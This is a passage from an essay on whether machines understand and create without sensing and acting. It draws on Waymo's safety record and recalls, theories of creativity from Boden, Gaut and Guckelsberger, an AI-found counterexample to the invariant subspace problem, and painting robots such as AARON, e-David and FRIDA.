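Coping with varied circumstances is the test of practical understanding, so the crash record is relevant. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The company counted 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where it would have expected 93 from human drivers.

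These are the company's own figures, and they depend on some judgement. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. A smaller, independent comparison also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than people. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported. It found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where there was relatively little data.

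The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the institute's study. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during that period, and they often drove empty, so fewer people could be injured.

Crash counts without mileage can mislead. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that the rate per mile fell. The institute also counted 50 crashes involving cars from Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, and 10 involving Zoox. These counts don't show which company was safer, because neither published its driverless mileage. According to the institute, only Waymo publishes this figure, so there is no comparable rate for Tesla's driverless cars.

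Even a very low crash rate is ambiguous evidence that a self-driving car understands the road. People sometimes crash because they are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones, and a self-driving car doesn't have these problems. It could therefore crash less often than people while understanding less about traffic, especially if the situations that require understanding are rare.

### Buses, floods and dark traffic lights

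Unusual situations are more informative, because habits learned from ordinary traffic are less likely to be enough. In most US states, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, explains why some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for such buses and then drove on. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then calculated that they were in the school bus's way and, in the filing's words, "reasoned" that they should proceed.

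The cars had detected the bus, and driving on would have made sense if it had been trying to get past. But drivers stop for school buses because children may cross the road, and a driver who understands this won't usually think the bus needs them to move. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and issued a recall in December. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the update and NHTSA is investigating whether the remedy was adequate.

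At least one later incident also involved human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that correctly stopped for a bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

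On 20 April 2026, another empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit, in San Antonio according to The Next Web (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going. Slowing down is sensible on a wet road but doesn't help much if the water is deep enough to carry the car away. Waymo's first remedy was to restrict when and where its cars could drive, to make them less likely to encounter a flood.

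The cars also had trouble with roadworks. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs six times, and in May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area incidents to software that failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

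Waymo's cars were too cautious during a large San Francisco power cut in December 2025. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights in one day. But they sometimes asked a person to confirm, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that a surge in these requests delayed the replies, which added to the congestion. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, explains that such cars generally stop when they are unsure. A person who has passed three dark lights and a street of unlit shops will guess that there is a power cut and expect the next light to be dark too. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages.

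The sensors registered the bus, the water and the dark lights, but the software handled them badly, so better cameras would not have prevented most of these failures. People also drive into floods and past school buses, so a failure of this kind doesn't prove that a driver understands nothing. It does show that constant feedback from the road hadn't taught these cars some things that most people learn without experiencing them, such as that they could lose a car in a flood.

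### Why developers add language and world models

Majumdar describes a Tesla whose software treated an empty, awkwardly parked car as waiting in traffic and therefore likely to move. Majumdar thought the Tesla should have checked for a driver and concluded that the car would not move. That inference is now unreliable in any city with robotaxis, since an empty Waymo may well drive off. To handle both cases, a system has to represent what makes a car move, not only what moving cars usually look like.

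Language models are one possible source of such knowledge. Recordings of floods or of empty cars parked at odd angles are scarce, but people have written a great deal about both. In 2024, Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving system that they built on Google's Gemini model. It takes in camera images and writes the car's planned path as text. EMMA gained general knowledge this way, but at that stage it didn't use lidar or radar, which provide some of the car's best measurements. It could also process only a few images at a time and needed a lot of computing power.

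A learned world model can help the planner compare how a scene would develop after each possible action. Wayve used one to help its system represent how other road users would move. World models can also produce rare scenes, such as floods, so that the system can practice without putting a real car in danger. Their predictions may still be wrong about causes. Majumdar mentions two cars in a line that stop because the front one braked. A model that learned only that the cars tend to stop together could mispredict what happens if the rear one brakes first.

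Sensing may still be able to provide this knowledge. Developers may use language models because text is cheaper than more driving, and Majumdar thought it would be foolish to bet against companies that hope to solve rare cases with data alone. But companies are adding models that got much of their knowledge from the web, and employing people in Michigan to answer questions about buses, which suggests that sensors and feedback haven't yet given the cars everything they need.

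### Narrow understanding or control without it

On one reading, the car has practical understanding of a narrow subject. Unlike a thermostat, it copes with millions of arrangements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, predicts what they will do and changes its plans when those predictions are wrong. On this reading, its failures are gaps in its understanding, like those of a competent driver who has never seen snow.

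Seitz (2024), in *Minds, Brains, and AI*, takes the opposite view, that the car has control without understanding. Seitz argues that driving software fails in rare situations because it lacks the general knowledge people use when they drive, and calls the technology "completely bereft of any inherent ontology about what the world is actually like". The right reaction in an emergency may depend on knowing what kinds of things there are and how they move, but narrow software has learned only what ordinary driving requires.

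The flood and the school buses support Seitz up to a point, because the cars seemed to lack general knowledge. Seitz's "completely" is too strong, though, since software that distinguishes a cyclist from a lamppost and expects only the cyclist to move has at least a small inventory of what the world contains. Seitz also holds that thinking requires conscious awareness. If so, a car that isn't conscious doesn't think, however well it drives, and no driving test could settle whether it thinks.

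The first reading seems better for ordinary traffic. The second is closer to the truth for school buses and floods, since the cars responded to what they detected but apparently didn't grasp why it mattered. A car may therefore understand some parts of the road and not others. The tests with the ball would be a reasonable way to find out which parts it understands, and the crash rates and recall reports published so far can't replace them.

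A text-only model has nearly the opposite abilities. It can explain why a child may follow the ball and why a high wall would change the answer, but it can't detect the ball or brake. Connecting it to the car wouldn't be enough if it were slow. If the model took two seconds to reply, a car moving at 13 metres per second would travel 26 metres before it began to brake, 8 metres more than the whole stopping distance in the example.

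Slow advice can still be useful if it comes early. Near a school at half past eight, with cars double-parked and children on the pavement, there is good reason to slow down before any ball or child enters the road. A language model could supply that reason several seconds before the brakes were needed, provided the car's sensors had supplied its location.

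## Whether creativity requires sensing and acting

Understanding a subject is different from producing something new in it, and a machine could be good at one and poor at the other. A self-driving car that slows down for a ball drives well, for example, but hardly anyone would call it creative. In 2021 Guckelsberger and colleagues conjectured that embodiment shapes creativity "at least to some extent", and they didn't insist that the body be physical. The claim that a machine can't create anything unless it senses and acts is much stronger, and whether it is true depends partly on what counts as creating.

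### Definitions of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. "New" can mean new to whoever has the idea or new in history. If a child notices that 1 + 3 + 5 makes a square number, the idea is new in the first sense only, because the ancient Greeks already knew this.

Boden also distinguished three ways of arriving at such ideas. Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a metaphor does. Exploring means searching within the rules of a style for something nobody has found there, as a composer does when writing another fugue. Transforming changes one of the rules, allowing ideas that were impossible before. Boden's examples include Schoenberg giving up the home key and geometers dropping Euclid's axiom about parallel lines.

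These conditions don't include having eyes, hands or even a mind. If they are enough, experts can find out whether a machine is creative by examining what it produces. Boden herself regarded whether a computer could *really* be creative as a philosophical question that no such examination would settle.

Many philosophers think the three conditions are too weak. Frost on a window can be new, surprising and beautiful, but the window isn't creative. The philosopher Berys Gaut therefore requires an agent that makes the thing with a relevant purpose, some understanding of what it is doing, and the ability to judge the result. This rules out lucky accidents and mechanically trying every possibility. Other writers also require the purpose to be the agent's own.

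Researchers often sort these views by what they examine. In 1961 the education researcher Mel Rhodes distinguished four perspectives, which the computer scientist Anna Jordanous later adapted to machines:

| Perspective | What a judge examines | How sensing could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The finished poem, proof or chair | Only if machines without senses can't make good ones |
| Process | How the producer arrived at it | If a creative process has to include looking, listening or handling |
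| Producer | The maker's aims, knowledge and abilities | If only something with a body can have aims |
| Surroundings | Teachers, tools, rivals and audience | If the maker has to live among the people it makes things for |

Suppose a program picks notes at random and prints a million tunes, one of which is lovely. Someone who judges only the tune may call the program creative, but someone who considers how it was made won't, and may instead credit the person who listened to all the tunes and chose that one.

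Mathematicians also have to choose between judging the process and judging the product. *Reseña de «Is AI the end of math as we know it?»* (Alonso, 2026) summarises an article by the journalist Jordana Cepelewicz, who finds that they value the reasoning and the understanding above a correct but opaque answer. But some mathematicians judged the product when OpenAI published solutions to more than a hundred problems in October 2026. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative". Both used a trick from Sauer's own research on problems that seemed to have nothing in common, which makes them good examples of Boden's combining.

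### Judging work as it takes shape

A painter steps back from the canvas, dislikes the sky and repaints it. The simplest argument for senses starts from this habit:

1. Making something good involves judging it while it is unfinished and changing it accordingly.
2. Nobody can judge an unfinished work without perceiving it.
3. Perceiving a work requires senses.
4. So making something good requires senses.

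The best objection is that perceiving a draft requires different things in different arts. To judge a short story, a language model needs only the text, which it already has. So either premise 3 is false for stories, or reading text counts as sensing and a text-only model already has a sense. Music offers another example. Beethoven revised his late quartets on paper when he was almost completely deaf, which shows that a composer can judge a piece without hearing it. It doesn't show that someone who had never heard anything could compose, because Beethoven had already heard music for decades.

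A maker still needs access to the work in a form that reveals the qualities that matter, but this is a weaker requirement than sensing and acting. A text-only model that writes code for a drawing can calculate that two circles overlap, but it may well miss that the drawing looks like an owl. A camera would help it notice the resemblance, but the model would also need a standard for judging whether the resemblance is a flaw.

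### Materials that push back

Makers also get ideas from things going wrong. A potter tries to raise a tall vase, the clay sags, and the sag suggests a wide bowl. A guitarist with small hands can't reach a chord and finds a better one nearby. The argument runs:

1. Creative ideas often come from the unexpected ways in which materials and bodies limit what a maker can do.
2. Only a maker that acts on something physical and senses the result can meet such limits.
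3. So a maker without sensors and motors lacks an important source of creative ideas.

Premise 1 seems true, and the conclusion is suitably modest. Premise 2 is weaker, because a maker can also meet resistance from things that aren't physical. A poet who needs a rhyme for "silver" has to rethink the line, and may arrive at a thought that wouldn't have occurred to someone writing prose. A proof fails at a particular step, which shows which assumption to change. The coding agents described earlier illustrate that a machine can meet such obstacles through text alone.

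A defender of the view that creativity requires sensing and acting can reply that working with clay produces more surprises than working with a rhyme scheme. That may be true, and a simulation of clay can produce only the surprises that its physics allows. A machine meant to discover new things to do with clay should therefore probably work with real clay. But it doesn't follow that a machine must sense and act to be creative in writing sonnets.

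### Aims of one's own

Asking why a machine made something tends to lead back to its designer. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, imagine interviewing The Painting Fool, a program that paints portraits, and having it answer truthfully. It answers that it painted the sitter as it did because a newspaper article had set its simulated mood, and that it read the article because its programmer told it to. The programmer wanted it to have an interesting backstory so that it would appear more creative. Further questions never uncover a reason that belongs to the program itself.

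Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton conclude that creative machines need goals of their own, and they trace such goals to self-maintenance:

1. A system creates intentionally, in its own right, only if it acts on its own goals.
2. Goals are a system's own only if they derive from its concern with continuing to exist.
3. A system has that concern only if it maintains itself, could cease to exist, and acts to prevent this.
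4. So a system creates intentionally, in its own right, only if it maintains itself in this way.

Premises 2 and 3 come from the enactivist view that only a self-maintaining system has anything at stake. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton link this view to creativity. A system that keeps itself going in a changing world will meet disturbances it isn't prepared for. It can't carry a ready-made defence against all of them, because extra machinery requires energy and materials. So it must sometimes respond in a new way that helps it survive. They call this adaptive creativity and suggest that any living being may have it.

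On this view, a camera and motors are not enough to make a robot creative, and programming it to be curious doesn't help much either. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton ask why a robot should look for new stimuli instead of hiding in a dark room. Unless the reason relates to the robot's own survival, its curiosity still reflects someone else's goals.

They have more hope for a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much a system's actions can affect what it senses afterwards. Its usual definition is

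$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S'),$$

where $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the later sensor reading, and $I$ is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways, $p(a)$, of choosing actions. A robot with eight actions that reliably lead to eight different readings has an empowerment of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If it gets stuck in a corner where every action produces the same reading, it has none. The idea is that a system which can no longer affect what it senses can't feed or protect itself either, so a system that preserves its empowerment is, indirectly, looking after itself.

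Empowerment requires sensing, because the formula always gives zero without any readings. But those readings can be error messages, so a coding agent has empowerment too. To exclude it, one has to require that the threat to the system be physical, as Guckelsberger and colleagues do in their 2021 review when they reserve self-maintenance for systems with physical bodies. Of the 36 papers they reviewed, only the 2017 paper discussed self-maintenance in machines.

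The strongest objection to premise 2 is that people get their goals from parents, teachers and employers. Pope Julius II commissioned the Sistine Chapel ceiling, and nobody thinks less of Michelangelo's creativity for that. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton accept that human values come from a network of influences. They could reply that Michelangelo was a living being with his own reasons for taking the job. That is true, but his need to stay alive explains very little of what he painted, and people have ruined their health for their work. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton acknowledge a gap between their minimal systems and human creativity, and so far the theory explains bacteria better than it explains human art.

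They regard creativity as a contested concept and don't object to calling a program creative by other people's standards. Their conditions are for *intentional* creativity, and they share Froese and Ziemke's caution that even meeting them might not be sufficient.

### Meaning something by it

In 2015 Mohammad Majid al-Rifaie and Mark Bishop applied Searle's Chinese room to machines that make art. An argument in that spirit goes like this:

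1. To create a meaningful work, a producer has to mean something by it.
2. A producer can mean something only if its symbols are grounded.
3. Only senses can ground symbols.
4. So a producer without senses can't create a meaningful work.

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny premise 3. If training can connect a text-only model's words to the world, the argument fails. If it can't, the model's poems and its weather reports both lack that connection, so creativity raises no separate issue.

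The argument also doesn't apply to a carpet pattern, a fugue or a chess combination, which can be creative without referring to the world. It is more persuasive for a poem about losing a parent, which a reader may value partly because the poet has been through it, but a camera wouldn't give a machine that experience.

### Some arts or all creativity

The strength of the arguments about judging and about materials depends on the medium. They give good reason to think that sculpture, dance and cooking need sensing and acting, but even in these media someone else can do the sensing. For example, a text-only model could propose a sauce, a cook could taste it and report that it was flat, and the model could suggest adding lemon. Together, the cook and the model have a sense of taste, and whether the model is creative or merely helpful depends on which of the four perspectives one takes.

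The arguments about aims and meaning are the ones that would support the claim that all creativity needs sensing, because they are about the producer and so, if sound, apply to every field. But the argument about aims requires a body that maintains itself, which is far more than sensors, and the argument about meaning depends on a disputed premise about grounding. A creative achievement in which sensing played no part would refute the general claim. Mathematics is an obvious place to look for one, because people can prove things about an infinite-dimensional space without perceiving it.

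### A counterexample in mathematics

In December 2026 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem concerns operators, rules that move the points of a space in a linear way. On a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator $T$ has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector $v$ with

$$Tv = \lambda v$$

for some number $\lambda$. The operator stretches or rotates $v$ but keeps it on the same complex line. The line is therefore an invariant subspace, meaning that the operator never moves a point out of it. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space, the kind of space that physicists use in quantum mechanics, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

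Creativity does not require sensing and acting. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem whose only listed author is "Claude, Anthropic". An internal research version of Claude found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read it, confirmed it and worked with Claude on the presentation. The construction starts with operators on finite-dimensional spaces that send everything to zero when applied enough times. Each of these operators has invariant subspaces. Claude extended them over larger and larger spaces, took the limit, and proved by contradiction that the limit has no invariant subspace.

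Claude didn't start from nothing. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reports that it borrowed the idea of building the operator out of blocks from an October result by OpenAI, and devised another way for the blocks to interact. OpenAI had solved a different problem, about hyperinvariant subspaces, which every operator that commutes with $T$ must also leave in place. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, OpenAI kept the blocks apart using projections that commute with the operator. A projection $P$ leaves every point $x$ of its own range unchanged, so if $PT = TP$, then

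$$Tx = TPx = PTx,$$

and $Tx$ is in the range of $P$ as well. That range is an invariant subspace, exactly what a counterexample must not have. Claude instead coupled copies of a block through small perturbations. It kept the useful part of the earlier construction and replaced the part that would have made it fail.

The result easily meets Boden's conditions. It is new in history, and it answers a famous question. It should also have surprised at least some specialists, because two mathematicians announced a proof of the opposite answer in 2013, though they soon withdrew it, and two more preprints claimed the opposite in 2023. Claude reached the result by combining and exploring, without changing the rules of the field. Other AI results have come closer to changing them. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of the new methods in OpenAI's October release, describes one that replaces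 an existing set of tools for a related problem, but even this method does not change what counts as a proof.

Applying Gaut's account requires looking more closely at how Claude worked. Claude replaced the one feature that would have ruined the construction, which looks like judgement, and a supervisor would take it as a sign of understanding in a student. Someone persuaded by Searle will disagree, for reasons that are not specific to creativity.

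Purpose is harder to assess. Anthropic (2026) describes more fully an earlier case in which a staff member told Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. Claude didn't prove it then, though a proof obtained with AI followed in November. It did make progress on a related problem, raising the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic says Claude was sceptical of this result until it received "some encouraging prompts". If so, Claude was evaluating its own work, although a person supplied the aim and some of the persistence. Claude was less independent in other cases. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* credits Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, with using Claude to find a counterexample to another old conjecture in July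 2026.

Claude is not an intentional creator by the standard of Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, because it doesn't maintain itself. If their condition were a requirement for all creativity, this proof would be uncreative, even though the same five pages would have made a person's career. That position is consistent, but it is a judgment about the producer and doesn't make the proof any worse.

A better objection to the example is that Claude may have learned from pictures, even if it used none for the proof. Anthropic hasn't named the model, but Claude models normally accept images. The example is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that a machine must sense *while* creating than against the claim that it must have learned from sensory data at some point. A second objection draws on the linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez, who have argued that mathematical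 ideas grew out of bodily experiences such as collecting objects and moving along paths. If so, Claude borrowed ideas that people with bodies had first. But human mathematicians also borrow nearly all their ideas, and Claude came up with the coupling of the blocks.

### Whether a proof checker stands in for the senses

Someone who believes that creation requires feedback might say that Lean, a proof checker of the kind described earlier, gave Claude a substitute for senses. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that Lean requires every step, even steps a human author would leave out as obvious.

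Developers also use this loop for training. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes Seed-Prover 1.5, a system that learned through repeated interaction with Lean. Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, describes a tool that gives AI agents a live view of Isabelle, a program similar to Lean, much like the view human users have. Claude worked with the tool almost nonstop for three weeks and wrote over 100,000 lines to translate a recent theorem in financial mathematics into a form Isabelle could check.

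A checker thus gives a model two of the things that senses give a potter. It shows whether the unfinished work holds together, and it resists in ways that can suggest a change. But it can't establish that the model has proved what people wanted. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, warn that Lean certifies only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and that the statement may not mean what its reader thinks. A person therefore has to read the statement. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) did this for Claude's proof, confirming that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, and also ran the proof through three checkers. When the auditors deleted the word "closed" from the statement, Lean rejected the proof, as it should have, because without that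 word every operator has an invariant subspace.

A checker also does not measure novelty or value. Lean accepts any valid proof, whether it shows that two plus two is four or settles a famous problem, so someone still has to decide what is worth proving. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and included proofs of 30,300 theorems. It was useful work, but mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true.

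It is also unclear how much Lean contributed to finding the counterexample. The model had its proof by 14 November, and people could read and confirm it in ordinary mathematical language. If the formal version came afterwards, Claude had only text to inspect during the discovery. If Lean did guide the search, calling it a sense would preserve the claim that creativity needs sensing, but only in a weaker form, as would counting a keyboard as a sensor.

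### A manoeuvre missing from the training data

Sensing and acting aren't sufficient for creativity, since a thermostat does both and can repeat the same behavior for thirty years. A self-driving car is a more interesting case because it sometimes has to do something that nobody showed it.

A hypothetical self-driving car is waiting behind a parked lorry in a narrow street when an ambulance comes up behind it. Its training contained nothing like this. The car reverses a little way at an angle into an empty driveway, and the ambulance squeezes past.

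Whether the manoeuvre is new depends on how one describes it. Its exact path is new, but so is that of almost every car trip. As a way of letting an ambulance through, it is new to the car but familiar to human drivers, so it is creative at most in the weaker of Boden's senses. It may surprise the engineers, and it is certainly valuable to the patient in the ambulance.

Whether the car intended it is harder to tell. Suppose the software gives each option a penalty for delaying emergency vehicles, for discomfort and for departing from normal human driving, then picks the option with the lowest total. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

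| Option | Delay to the ambulance | Discomfort | Unlike human driving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the lorry | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Reverse into the driveway | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The car chooses the driveway. If the engineers had doubled the penalty for unusual driving, the driveway would have scored 11 and the car would have waited. The car needed its sensors to detect that the driveway was empty, but they were the same in both versions. It did something new because its search included the driveway and the penalty for unusual driving was low enough not to rule it out. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, didn't need a camera to play the move in the second game that astonished professional players. It also searched through possibilities and scored them.

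On Gaut's account, the reason for the choice matters more than how unusual it is. If the car had misclassified the driveway as a side street, the ambulance would have got through just as quickly, but nobody would call the error creative. In the version with the penalties, the software represents the delay to the ambulance, and that delay is the deciding factor. That seems enough for a modest kind of purpose, though the engineers chose what to penalise. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton would require more, because the ambulance doesn't affect whether the car continues to exist.

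Engineers could tell which version they had by using the same kind of test as for the ball in the road. If the car reversed to make way for the ambulance, it should stay behind the lorry when there is no ambulance, and look for another gap when a low wall blocks the driveway. If it reversed towards the driveway every time, the move was a quirk of its steering, even though reversing had helped the ambulance crew.

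## Robots that use feedback to paint, play music and improvise tools

Engineers have built robots that paint, improvise music and make tools out of whatever is nearby. To see what feedback contributes, we can ask how a robot's work would change if it stopped sensing its own results. Feedback might bring the work closer to what someone asked for, or make it more varied. It might also make the work different in kind, if what the robot senses changes its goal.

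### A program that drew without looking

The painter Harold Cohen began writing AARON, a program that makes freehand-looking drawings, in the mid-1970s. Cohen (1994) wrote in *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter* that the program worked "in feedback mode", because it based every decision on what it had already drawn. *IMPASTO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a much later painting robot, instead describes AARON's approach as open-loop.

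Both descriptions are fair, because AARON used a record of the drawing, not the drawing itself. Cohen explains in *What is an Image?* that the program had no access to visual data. To draw a line, it set a series of imaginary signposts and steered the pen towards each in turn, which he compared to driving off a main road into a narrow driveway. It also marked the grid cells its lines passed through, so that later shapes could stop at the edges of earlier ones. If the pen had run dry, the program would still have marked the line on the grid.

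AARON made thousands of different drawings this way, so a machine doesn't need a camera to produce varied work. But it had no way to judge whether one drawing was better than another, and it started each one as if it had never drawn before. Cohen found colour the hardest problem, and giving AARON an arm didn't help with that. When he had a painting machine running by the end of 1990, he still didn't know how to get AARON to choose colours, and at first it made only a few black-and-white brush drawings.

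Sundararajan (2013), in *Mind, Machine, and Creativity*, reports that Cohen consistently rejected claims that AARON was creative. The digital art magazine Right Click Save quotes his view that a program's creativity is limited by "its ability to modify its own criteria". This demanding standard is useful for judging robots that can see what they have painted.

### Correcting a painting stroke by stroke

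e-David, a painting robot at the University of Konstanz, is an industrial arm with a brush and a camera. A person gives it a picture to reproduce. Deussen, Lindemeier and colleagues (2012), in *Feedback-guided Stroke Placement for a Painting Machine*, describe how it proceeds, using thinned black ink:

1. **Image.** The camera photographs the canvas.
2. **Comparison.** The software finds places where the canvas is still too light compared with the target picture. It leaves out places where the ink may be wet.
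3. **Simulated strokes.** At thousands of random positions, it tries out 540 possible strokes, which differ in length, width and direction, and estimates what each would do to the canvas.
4. **Choice.** It scores the strokes and keeps the best.
5. **Execution.** The arm paints about 300 of them.
6. **New image.** The camera photographs the result, and the cycle starts again. It ends when the software repeatedly fails to find a stroke worth adding.

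The score in step 4 is

$$q = w\,h + (1-w)\,a + c,$$

where $h$ is high if the area under the stroke should be a single shade, $a$ is high if the stroke runs in a preferred direction, $c$ measures how well the available paint matches, and $w$ sets the balance between the first two. A finished picture took 30,000 to 40,000 strokes and 10 to 15 hours.

To test the feedback loop, Deussen and colleagues crimped the paper, which brought one side closer to the brush and made the strokes there too thick. The robot placed fewer strokes on that side, and the greys came out similar to those on flat paper. This is good evidence that feedback corrected an error the robot's program didn't specifically account for, though they judged the match by eye and didn't repeat the test with the camera off.

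*Self-Improving Robotic Brushstroke Replication* (2018) comes closer to comparing a robot's painting with and without feedback. The robot copied a single stroke painted by a person, photographed its attempt, worked out where the brush had lagged behind, and tried again. In ten experiments, each new attempt reduced the average distance from the original by about 14 millimetres. The first attempt shows roughly what the robot could do without seeing its result, so the improvement is due to feedback.

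The same paper explains that if e-David drips paint, the software registers the drip as a patch of the wrong colour and the robot paints over it. The argument that makers get ideas from materials that resist them depends on the maker seeing a new possibility in an accident, as the potter sees a bowl in the sagging vase. e-David can detect an accident like the drip, but it can only correct it to match the target picture. Feedback makes this robot's painting more accurate and removes the surprises. This fits the team's hypothesis, described on RobotArt's *e-David* page, that the technical part of painting is an optimisation process.

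Wang and colleagues' robot, IMPASTO, goes further by learning how its brush behaves. It painted about 900 practice strokes, without human demonstrations, and used them to train a model that predicts how a stroke will change the canvas. When it copies a painting, it plans five strokes, makes two, looks again and replans. On two paintings of 17 and 18 strokes, its error was on average 10.55% lower than with a brush model based on FRIDA, an earlier robot. The robot replanned with both models, so this result shows the value of a better brush model rather than of visual feedback.

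A robot doesn't always need a camera, even to draw accurately. *Autonomous Visual Rendering using Physical Motion* (2017) compares its own drawing method, which uses no visual feedback, with that of Paul, a portrait-drawing robot that can use a camera to guide its shading. The new method did comparably well. The two methods differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the camera's effect, and the paper suggests that adding a camera to the new method would improve its results.

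### A goal in words leaves more room

Copying a photograph is an unpromising way to look for creativity. Schaldenbrand, McCann and Oh (2022), in *FRIDA*, let a person describe the goal in words, such as "Albert Einstein dancing", and optionally supply a picture whose style the robot should follow. FRIDA starts with a random plan for the whole painting and adjusts all the strokes together in simulation. The robot then paints the first batch, photographs the canvas and adjusts the rest of the plan. Slightly simplified, the adjustment is

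$$p_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{p} \sum_i w_i\, l_i\big(r(p),\, t\big).$$

Here $p$ is the plan for the remaining strokes, $r(p)$ is a simulation of the canvas after those strokes, and $t$ is the person's goal. Each $l_i$ measures one kind of mismatch between the simulated canvas and the goal, such as how poorly the picture fits the description, and $w_i$ switches that measure on or off.

A new photograph changes $r(p)$, because the software simulates the remaining strokes on top of the real canvas. It doesn't change the goal, $t$. The algorithm therefore reassesses only how to reach its goal, although Schaldenbrand and colleagues write that FRIDA continually reassesses its goals. They acknowledge that their robot is far more constrained than a human artist in this respect and leave the creation of novelty to future work.

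Many different pictures would fit "Albert Einstein dancing", so an accident with the brush can push FRIDA towards a different one. Schaldenbrand and colleagues painted this subject with and without replanning, and found that the plan moved further from the original with replanning. They compare this to how human artists work, but a plan can also change because the robot keeps making mistakes. They didn't test whether people preferred the replanned painting or whether it fitted the description better. A survey in the same paper used simulated paintings to compare ways of measuring mismatch. So there is some evidence that feedback makes FRIDA's paintings more varied, but none yet that it makes them better.

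### Painting with a partner

A human partner introduces surprises that a brush would not. In *CoBrush* (Qin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot take turns painting on one canvas. The person first sets a theme. After each of the person's turns, a vision-language model uses a photograph of the canvas to propose what to add next, such as "eyes and nose", and where. An image generator then produces an example, and the robot paints it.

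The robot's use of feedback goes beyond error correction, because what it sees affects which subjects it paints. The theme stays fixed, so the model chooses subjects roughly as an illustrator does for someone else's book. Participants in normal sessions rated its choices 7.5 out of 10, and others who added prominent content that didn't fit the theme still rated them 6.8.

Qin and colleagues also tested a version that painted only once. GPT-4.1 rated how likely it was that the subjects people had asked for appeared in the right places, and the full system scored 70.75 out of 100, against 47.30 for the single-turn version. This difference can't be attributed to feedback alone, because the single-turn version lacked the components that choose a subject and a place for it, and had only one turn to paint what people wanted, while the full system typically had four or five. A fairer comparison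 would use a system that takes just as many turns and keeps all the planning components, but sees only the first photograph.

In *Artists' Views on Robotics Involvement in Painting Productions* (Cocchella, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), eight professional artists each painted three times with another artist and then three times with a robot that did not respond to what they painted. For each robot session, the researchers had generated 330 strokes in advance with FRIDA's planning software. The artists could start and pause the robot.

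Some found this irritating. One called the robot "mostly unhelpful" because there was basically no way to communicate with it. But another said that it "really inspired me to work differently than I normally do", and a third felt freer with it than with a human partner, because dominating a person would have been rude. They called the marks random or predictable, and several wished the robot could respond to the canvas or negotiate with them.

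A robot can therefore contribute to creative work without sensing anything about it, as long as its partner can sense the work. The study can't show whether a responsive robot would have inspired the artists more, because they never worked with one. The artists also all painted with the human first, so some of the difference may be due to practice or to the novelty of the robot.

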